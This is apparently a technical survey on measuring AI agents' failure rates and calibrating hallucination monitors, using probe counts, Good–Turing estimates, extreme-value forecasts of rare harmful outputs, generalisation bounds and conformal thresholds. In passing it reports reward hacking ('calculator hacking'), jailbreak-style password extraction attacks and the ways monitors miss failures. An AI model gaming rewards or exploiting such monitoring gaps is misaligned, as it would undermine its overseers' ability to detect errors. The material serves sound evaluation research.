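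The search can end even sooner if the agent fails often. If it gets seven of the ten starting questions wrong, the share of wrong answers is already 70%, and the search can stop with only seven failures in the store. But if a reliable agent answers at least half the questions correctly even near its known failures, the share may never reach 60%, and the search will need another stopping condition.

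These examples also show why the share is hard to compare between agents. A figure of 60% could reflect a weak agent, a search that has settled on one bad subject, or a broad search that has found many bad subjects. ProbeLLM has a fixed search budget and gives a bonus to branches with few probes, which steers the search toward less-explored branches. HalMit returns to random questions only after correct replies, so it explores new subjects least when its current subject keeps producing failures.

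### Whether similar questions fail alike

HalMit's first stage depends most directly on the fourth premise. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested a similar premise in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*. They wanted to shorten benchmarks by removing questions whose embeddings were close to those of other questions. To see whether such questions were interchangeable, they paired each removed question with the nearest one they kept and compared the results of 66 language models on each pair.

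If neighbouring questions were equally hard, the share of models that solved one should predict the share that solved the other. The correlation between these shares was positive but weak, averaging between 0.10 and 0.21 on the four benchmarks, compared with about zero for random pairs. On the three benchmarks with subject labels, random pairs from the same subject had a correlation between 0.09 and 0.11, so some of the similarity came from the subject alone.

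Kjorvezir and colleagues then replaced each neighbour with a random question of the same subject and difficulty, which made almost no difference. On the science benchmark GPQA, 58.2% of models had the same result on both neighbouring questions, compared with 57.7% for the replacement pairs. On the other two benchmarks with subject labels, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points.

Embeddings therefore gave some information about subject and difficulty but very little else. The study's pairs were separate benchmark questions, whereas HalMit's search generates variants of a failed question, which may be closer to each other and more likely to fail together. It is unclear whether a nurse's question would be that close to a stored variant.

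Nearby questions can share a verdict simply because they cover the same subject. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space: Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) placed questions in a space built from the internal representations of five models. For one model, Pythia, a question and its nearest neighbour had the same verdict 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83.3%, compared with 77.3% expected by chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

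Nearest-neighbour lookup has done better in larger studies of routers, programs that choose which of several models should answer a question. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. A simple method that finds the nearest past questions and checks which models answered them correctly was among the top two on every benchmark. Stored results can therefore be about as useful as a more complicated prediction made from the question alone.

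But even the best methods were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than an ideal router that always picked a model with a correct answer when one existed. Lu and colleagues found that the routers mostly learned which models were better overall, not which would succeed on a particular question. Using about ten times as many training questions, along with larger embedding models and further training, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Choosing between models is a different task from predicting one agent's failures, but the result suggests that simply adding more failures to HalMit's store may bring limited gains.

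If HalMit predicts failures mainly from a question's subject, a hospital could get much of the benefit from a table of failure rates by subject. HalMit's experiments don't include this baseline. A fair test would check whether the monitor can tell right answers from wrong ones within a narrow subject, such as children's antifungal doses, where the table would give every question the same score.

### Choosing a similarity threshold

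A small change in wording can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. Suppose a stored failure concerns a child's dose of one antifungal. A question about an adult's dose of the same drug has a similarity of 0.93 to it, and the agent answers correctly. A question about a child's dose of another antifungal has a similarity of 0.85 to the stored failure, and the agent gets it wrong. Any threshold low enough to match the second question to the stored failure will also match the first.

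Semantic caches have the same problem. They save money by reusing an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general argument that no threshold can accept a suitable question and reject an unsuitable one if the unsuitable question is at least as similar to the stored one.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured how often this kind of reuse went wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate was 11.4% on a set of LMArena queries and 34.3% on a set of short search queries. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the error rates to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache could reuse answers for only 36% and 11% of queries. These results are a reason not to assume that a similarity of 0.8 means two questions are nearly the same. HalMit has an easier task in one respect, because two questions can have different answers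 and still be equally risky.

The meaning of 0.8 also depends on the embedding model. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, found that random pairs of queries had an average similarity of about zero with one embedding model and between 0.69 and 0.76 with another. The threshold of 0.55 they had used with the first model accepted essentially every pair with the second.

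This is a particular concern for HalMit because its embedding model, m3e-base, tends to give high similarities. In *请问计算相似性的时候,用向量的欧式距离还是内积比较好呢?* (2023), firdota's Chinese-language discussion thread about measuring similarity, posted on the model's download page, another user remarked that all the cosine similarities came out high. Moka, which publishes m3e-base, confirmed that the model had a calibration problem. If unrelated medical questions often score above 0.8, HalMit will flag many of them as soon as the store contains three failures. Anyone installing the monitor should first measure the similarity of random pairs from their own domain.

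Another limitation is that HalMit stores only failures, which a different threshold would not fix. Suppose 43 of the search's probes have a similarity above 0.8 to the nurse's question, and the agent failed on three of them. The failure rate among these probes is only 7%, but HalMit flags the question because it finds three failures and has no record of the 40 correct answers. It would give the same warning if there were only three nearby probes and the agent had failed on all of them.

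Keeping the correct answers would let the monitor estimate a local failure rate and use it to set the threshold. The search already generates these answers and the judge already evaluates them, so storing them would take little extra work. However, the search is designed to concentrate on failures, so the raw rate would probably overstate the risk. It would also be very uncertain in areas with few probes.

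## How many probes are enough, and drawn from where

HalMit's search stops once enough probes have exposed hallucinations. A tester may send a more reliable agent thousands of probes and find no failures. How strongly this result suggests that the agent will be reliable in use depends on the number of probes and how closely they resemble the queries it will receive.

### What clean probes show

Suppose an agent fails on a share ε of its deployment queries, and a tester draws m probes at random from the same traffic. Each probe succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that all of them succeed is:

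(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the failure rate ε is 0.1%, 1,000 probes will find no failures 37% of the time, and 3,000 will find none 5% of the time. So if 3,000 probes find no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/m for m probes without a failure, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many probes. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

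A million deployment queries could still contain up to a thousand failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million. It will produce one a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Ruling out such a rate would take about three million probes without a failure, and even those could miss a trigger that someone had deliberately made rarer.

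The probes must also be separate random draws. Suppose a tester asks 300 questions ten times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given question. The repeats then add no information, so the limit on the failure rate is 1%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 separate draws would give.

But one clean reply to a question is weak evidence that the model will always answer it well, even though thousands of clean replies are good evidence about its average behavior. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

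A lenient verifier weakens the result further. If it catches only half of the agent's wrong answers, 3,000 clean probes support an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate.

### Failure rates from a search

None of this applies to an adaptive search such as Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM, in which earlier results determine the next probe. Such a search runs most of its probes where the agent is weak, so the failure rate it finds depends on the search as well as the agent.

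Suppose the medical agent fails on 1% of routine questions and 30% of unusual ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of question occurs:

| Where the questions come from | Share that are unusual | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A general ward | 10% | 3.9% |
| A specialist clinic | 40% | 12.6% |
| A search for failures | 90% | 27.1% |

The agent is the same in every row. A tester who knows its two failure rates can calculate the overall failure rate for any hospital from its mix of questions. For the general ward, it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

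This correction works only if the probes within each group are representative. If the search also picked the hardest of the unusual questions, 30% is too high, and changing the weights will not fix it.

Importance sampling is a finer version of the same correction. It weights each result by how often the case occurs in deployment, divided by how often the tester sampled it. If a search generates one type of question 20 times as often as nurses ask it, each failure on that type counts as a twentieth of a failure.

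Angell and colleagues applied the method to answers instead of questions. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. An outsider cannot alter a closed model this way, but could reweight queries if they knew how often users asked them. ProbeLLM generates its own questions, so those frequencies are unknown. Reweighting also cannot correct for types of question that the search never produces.

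OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other used a random sample of real conversations. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, and the random sample 92%.

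### Coverage of queries and of failure modes

Coverage can mean either the share of deployment queries that belong to kinds the tester has probed (query coverage) or the share of the agent's failure modes that the tester has found (failure-mode coverage).

Probes can cover most of the queries an agent receives and still miss all of its failure modes. Suppose a hospital's probes cover adult doses and drug interactions, which make up 85% of nurses' questions. Query coverage is then 85%, but if the agent fails only on questions about children's doses and pregnancy, the probes have found none of its failure modes.

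Nobody knows the full list of failure modes, so a tester cannot calculate failure-mode coverage directly. A related quantity is easier to estimate, namely the probability that the next failure will belong to a mode the tester has not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

probability of a new mode ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of failures collected, and f₁ is the number of failure modes seen exactly once. If a tester has collected 500 failures and 25 modes have been seen exactly once, the estimate is 25/500, or 5%.

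We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 500 failures in turn and checking whether its mode appears among the other 499. The mode will be missing for exactly the 25 failures whose modes occurred once, so 5% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

The 5% is a share of failures, so if the agent fails on 2% of queries, about one query in 1,000 will expose a new failure mode.

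The estimate also does not determine how many modes are missing. The unseen 5% could consist of 50 modes that each cause 0.1% of failures, or 500 that each cause 0.01%. A tester who has found 60 modes would have found 55% of all modes in the first case and 11% in the second.

### How far to trust the estimate

Good–Turing has a mathematical guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses in an analysis of the facts that a model's training data contains. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than:

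1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 500 failures, the error bound at 95% confidence is 23 percentage points, so if the estimate is 5%, the true figure could be as high as about 28%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take roughly 260,000 failures.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) simulates software with 20 equally common defects. After 50 reports, the estimated share of defects not yet reported averaged 8.1%, and the true share averaged 7.7%.

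The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative one. In the same simulation, it was at least as high as the true share in just 57% of samples, so a tester who needs a safe limit should add a margin.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into modes. Of ProbeAgent's 1,244 explained failures, 361 were alone in their group, so the formula would give 29%. Broader groups would lower this figure without making the agents more reliable.

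The same problem affects query coverage, because a tester has to decide which queries count as the same kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied this with data from wearable sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of states from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. A tester can therefore make coverage look higher by using broader categories.

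For an agent, a useful category may have to include the next action as well as the situation. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, examined a company's log of 1.6 million purchasing events. They expanded 42 workflow states to 668 by adding details such as the order's value and whether a person or a system was acting. About 1.7% of next-step decisions had fewer than 50 precedents in the log, and 12.5% had fewer than 1,000. The study's simulated agent chose the most common next step, so these figures don't measure a language model's errors.

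### Lessons from software testing

Good–Turing assumes that each failure is an independent draw from an unchanging source. Software testers have seen what happens when this assumption fails through their work with fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes and security flaws.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared fuzzing to an ecologist's search for new species. The inputs are like captured animals, and the program behaviours they trigger are like species. If a fuzzer has found no bug, the chance that its next input will trigger any new behaviour is an upper limit on what Böhme calls the residual risk, the chance that the input will reveal a bug. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates had reasonably low bias even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to earlier results.

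In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimated the risk in adaptive searches. As a search learns, its chance of finding a particular bug rises, so its early results make the later risk look too low. An engineer relying on such an estimate might stop a search that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

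Searching for an agent's failures could cause the same error in another way. If a program follows each new failure with ten close variants, most failure modes will soon have been seen more than once. The number of modes seen only once then falls towards zero, and so does the Good–Turing estimate, however many modes remain undiscovered. A tester who wants to use Good–Turing should keep a separate random sample for it.

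The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when several new things appear together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth input reaches a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of program elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such element, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction suits agents, because one long run can contain several new errors but should be counted only once.

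Even a correct estimate applies only to the source of the probes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes residual risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources will find a flaw the tester missed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the formula has a different meaning when the reports come from users. A fuzzer may often reach a bug that users almost never encounter. To estimate what nurses are likely to meet next, the medical agent's tester needs failures from nurses' questions, because failures from a question generator show only how likely that generator is to find something new.

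Researchers have applied these estimates to language models, but mostly to count things other than failure modes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a model can produce but has not yet produced. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) estimates how many new meanings could still appear after a model has answered one question 15 times. In its example, 21 meanings remain unseen, each with a probability of 1%, so five more answers would reveal about one new meaning on average.

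### Forecasting the worst query

Even when an agent passes a probe, the result contains information about how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues used this information to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Researchers measured this probability for each query, then tried to use a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of deployment queries.

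The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and estimates S, the share of all queries that score higher, for each. It then fits a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies events such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values follow the Gumbel distribution, in which ln S falls roughly in a straight line.

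For the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In the invented example below, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million | test |
| Worst in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 | test |
| Worst in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | forecast |

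A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly show no failure here. But the forecast suggests that a large deployment will include a query that produces the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of just the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer think a model is safe to release.

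The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests also required the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues used only text from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were still off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But this took at least a million answers, and 100 samples per query are rarely enough to detect an elicitation probability far below 1%.

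### When the forecast is too low

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

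A different source of prompts cannot explain this result, at least in the example they show in detail, because they split one set of prompts at random into 250 for the test and 2,050 to stand in for deployment. The forecast was still too low by a factor of about 60, and the most dangerous prompts lay well above the line.

One possible cause is a rare kind of query that a small test usually misses. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case, in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. By the formula for clean probes, a random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its scores come only from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from them cannot account for the attacks.

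Differences between test and deployment queries make the problem worse. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and deployment contained the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two very similar distributions can have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast, which only someone with access to its weights can do.

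### Logged traffic as a source of probes

The obvious way to make probes representative is to draw them from real queries. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies that showed each kind to forecast its rate after release.

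Testers using this method still have to sample enough conversations and recognise misbehaviour in them. The team set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. By the 3/m rule, showing that a rate is below this level would take about 100,000 clean conversations, even with a perfect checker.

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The new method's advantage was mainly in predicting change. It beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

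The forecast's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the training reward that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic tools may therefore matter even more than realistic questions when probing agents.

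The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital's medical agent could fall into all three groups, so the hospital would learn more from its own log. It could draw a random sample of nurses' questions, run them through the agent in a test environment, and have pharmacists check the answers. This takes more work than checking benchmark questions with known answers, but the failure rate would apply to the hospital's traffic.

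Outside auditors usually have no such log. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that often only developers have access to the most informative evidence about how frontier models behave. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a public substitute and found that forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative.

### When the queries change

A log contains past queries, and users' questions change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such drift in WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. Prompts differed between periods, and much more between places such as California and Tokyo. Average similarity scores were 0.54 across time and 0.05 across regions.

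To see whether these differences mattered, they trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one setting and tested them in another. The average loss of 73% they report is the share of head-to-head comparisons these models lost to models trained on prompts from the new setting. The experiment shows that a change of users can matter for small, specially trained models, but it does not measure how much a general-purpose agent's failure rate would rise.

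Recent logs should be more useful than old ones. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but later concluded that the latest traffic might have been better. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more during one model's deployment than when a new model replaced it, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

A change in the mix of questions is fairly easy to correct for. If unusual questions rise from 10% to 40% of the medical agent's traffic, its failure rate rises from 3.9% to 12.6%. As long as the agent stays the same, the hospital can calculate the new rate by sorting recent questions into usual and unusual ones, without checking any new answers.

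The same change weakens the evidence from clean probes. Suppose the hospital sent 3,000 random probes without a failure when 10% of questions were unusual. About 300 of those probes were unusual, which shows only that the agent fails on less than 1% of such questions. If unusual questions grow to 40% of the traffic, the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The 3,000 clean probes set no limit on the failure rate for kinds of questions that did not exist when the hospital ran the test, such as the dose of a newly approved drug.

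## What a generalisation bound guarantees

If 3,000 random probes find no failures, a tester can put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. Learning theory extends this reasoning to samples that contain errors. A generalisation bound is a proved limit, under stated assumptions and confidence level, on how far the error rate on new data can exceed the error rate on a sample. HalMit's failure boundary, which Liu and colleagues also call a generalization bound, is not a limit of this kind.

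### A limit on missed failures

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 of its medical agent's failures, drawn independently from those that nurses encounter, and its monitor flags 950 of them. The observed miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher, because these failures may have been unusually easy to detect. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such luck. With m failures, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most:

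e^(−2mt²)

If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.05), it can solve for t:

t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) = √(ln 20/2,000) = 0.039

At 95% confidence, the monitor misses at most about 8.9% of failures. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when rates are low, but the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a limit of about 6.3% from the same data.

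Both figures assume that the hospital chose the monitor's threshold before looking at these failures. If it tried 100 thresholds on them and kept the best, that threshold probably looked better than it was. For example, if 100 unrelated monitors all truly missed 6.5% of failures, the best of them would typically appear to miss about 4.5%.

To allow for this, the limit has to hold for all 100 settings at once. The chance that at least one of them is misleading is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so each can have only a 0.05% chance instead of 5%:

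t = √((ln 100 + ln 20)/2,000) = 0.062

The limit rises to about 11.2%. It depends on the logarithm of the number of settings, so even a million settings would raise it only to 14.2%.

This formula works for any 100 monitors, however different they are. If the 100 monitors are thresholds on one fixed score, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality brings the limit back to 8.9%. The hospital still needs the larger margin if it also tried different scores, prompts or models. Alternatively, it could choose a setting using 500 of the failures and test it on the other 500. If that setting missed 5% of the second half, the limit would be 10.5%.

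These limits apply to the average over all failures. If 50 of the 1,000 failures concerned children's antifungal doses, the monitor could have missed all 50 and caught everything else, and the limit would still be 8.9%. The hospital could calculate a separate limit for those questions, but with only 50 failures the margin would be 17 percentage points.

### Bounds for language models

Researchers have used the same reasoning to ask whether language models learn general patterns or only memorise their training text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, started from this formula:

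R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

Here h is a model, R̂(h) is its average error on m training examples, R(h) is its expected error on new ones, and Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 for an error rate. P(h) is a weight that researchers give each possible model before seeing the data, and the weights must add up to at most 1. With 100 equally weighted thresholds, P(h) is 1/100 and the formula gives the 11.2% above.

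A language model has so many possible settings that weighting them all equally would make the bound vacuous, or too loose to be informative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an error-rate limit above 100%. Lotfi and colleagues also call a bound vacuous if it guarantees no better performance than random guessing.

Compression solves this problem by giving more weight to models with short descriptions. A model that fits into C bits gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. The margin then reaches 100 percentage points when the compressed model takes up about 2.9 bits per training example. The bound is therefore useful only when the compressed model is small relative to its training data.

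In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example, which limited them to a very small model. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 under tight restrictions that let them store it in few bits. They proved that its first choice for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary version was vacuous.

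A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the team replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version for sequences. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use publicly available models stored at about two bits per parameter. The limit on next-token error was 47.50% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.26% for LLaMA2-70B. The larger model has the looser limit because its size widens the margin, which by the formula above is roughly 20 percentage points for the 70B model and 6 for the 7B model. Liu and colleagues' HalMit paper (2025) still describes such bounds as vacuous for models with billions of parameters.

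Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much a model's loss varies from token to token. On the Pythia models, their bound improved as model size increased. The gap between the bound and the training loss is still wide. In their worked example, it is about 1.8 nats per token, on a training loss of about 2.

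Whether a bound is informative also depends on the amount of data. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small with 200,000 calibration samples, slightly better than the 15.62 bits for guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

None of these results helps a hospital decide whether to trust an answer. They concern next-token prediction, in which a harmless synonym counts as an error and a false statement copied from the training text does not. The 2024 bound covers only new tokens drawn to follow contexts that appeared in the data. Because the bounds limit average error over a huge body of text, a model could satisfy them and still be wrong about every antifungal dose. Calculating them also requires the compressed weights, which an outsider does not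 have for a closed model.

### Bounds for a judge

Recent work applies compression to models that check other models' outputs, which is much closer to monitoring. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adapts existing safety classifiers using labelled prompts and responses. The original classifier is fixed in advance, so only the adaptation counts towards the description length.

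The smallest adaptation, to a model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 80 bits. By the formula above, this would add about 19 percentage points to the error rate with 792 labelled examples and 1 point with 300,567. The team used a sharper formula, which gave error limits between 16.9% and 22.6% for the most compact adaptations on the largest dataset. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, produced adaptations of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, which made the bounds vacuous. But the compact judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those trained with LoRA.

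The main advantage of this approach is that developers can use all their labelled examples for both training and certification. A hospital that can set aside 1,000 labelled examples can instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to any judge, without knowing how the judge works. Both kinds of guarantee require new cases to come from the same source as the sample. Lamb and colleagues specify that the monitored model, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts must stay the same, so the guarantee no longer applies if the vendor rewrites the medical agent's system prompt.

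### Choosing a threshold from successful runs

A hospital may want to choose its false-alarm rate in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. Split-conformal calibration does this using only successful runs:

1. Finish building the monitor, so that nothing about it depends on the calibration runs.
2. Score n new successful runs. If the monitor scores a run at every step, keep the highest score.
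3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any future run that scores above the k-th score.

With 99 successful runs and a target of 10%, k is 90. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the others. Only ten of those positions are above the 90th score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. This bound holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores. With fewer than nine successful runs, k is larger than n and the monitor cannot flag anything. A target of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs.

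The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. A single set of 99 runs may produce a threshold that is too low, and about one set in 20 will lead to a false-alarm rate above 15%. With 999 runs, about one set in 20 will lead to a rate above 11.6%. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for agent runs this way and measured average false-alarm rates of 10.8% to 13.1% on one benchmark, against a target of 10%.

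The guarantee also applies only to the average over all kinds of question. If 10% of the successful runs involve unusual questions, the monitor could flag 40% of those and 6.7% of the rest and still meet the target.

Calibrating on successful runs guarantees a false-alarm rate, but it does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have the same false-alarm rate and would catch about 10% of failures.

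### Combining several detectors

A hospital might want to flag an answer if any of several detectors finds it suspicious, but this gives it several chances of a false alarm. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, correct for this by treating each detector as a statistical test. They compare a new question's score with scores for questions the model answered correctly and calculate a p-value:

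p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high)/(1 + number of calibration questions)

If three of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04.

The method then sorts the detectors' p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is stricter than the target rate. With four detectors and a 10% target, the limits are about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, in that order, before a small safety adjustment. The method flags the question if any p-value is below its limit. One detector with strong evidence can therefore trigger a flag, as can several with weaker evidence.

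The guarantee is stronger than the one from split-conformal calibration, which holds only on average. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But this guarantee also depends on the labels. A question counted as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, so the labels can be wrong where word overlap is a poor measure of correctness. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so detectors that all measure disagreement between answers can still miss an error the model makes consistently.

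### When new runs differ from the old ones

The rank argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. This condition can fail if users' questions change or if the vendor changes how it runs the model.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the second effect with a related method in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. The method answers a multiple-choice question with a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. They kept the questions and the trained models the same but changed the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. Across eight small models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell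 to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst choice of calibration settings.

At a lower temperature, a correct option ranked second gets less probability and can fall below a cutoff set at a higher temperature. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets include the right answer more often than guaranteed.

One remedy is to calibrate separately under every setting and use the most cautious threshold. This restored the 90% rate in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but the sets became larger and so less informative. For a monitor that limits false alarms, the most cautious threshold is the highest one, which would let more failures through. A customer who cannot see or control the vendor's settings may not be able to calibrate this way.

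### Declining to answer

A system can decline some questions to limit errors among the answers it gives, instead of limiting false alarms. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The system answers only when a risk score is below a threshold, and it certifies the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test.

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, which allows the fewest answers, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate at 90% confidence. If the limit is below the target, the procedure moves to the next, more lenient threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed. It can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Testing many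 thresholds in this order therefore needs no extra margin.

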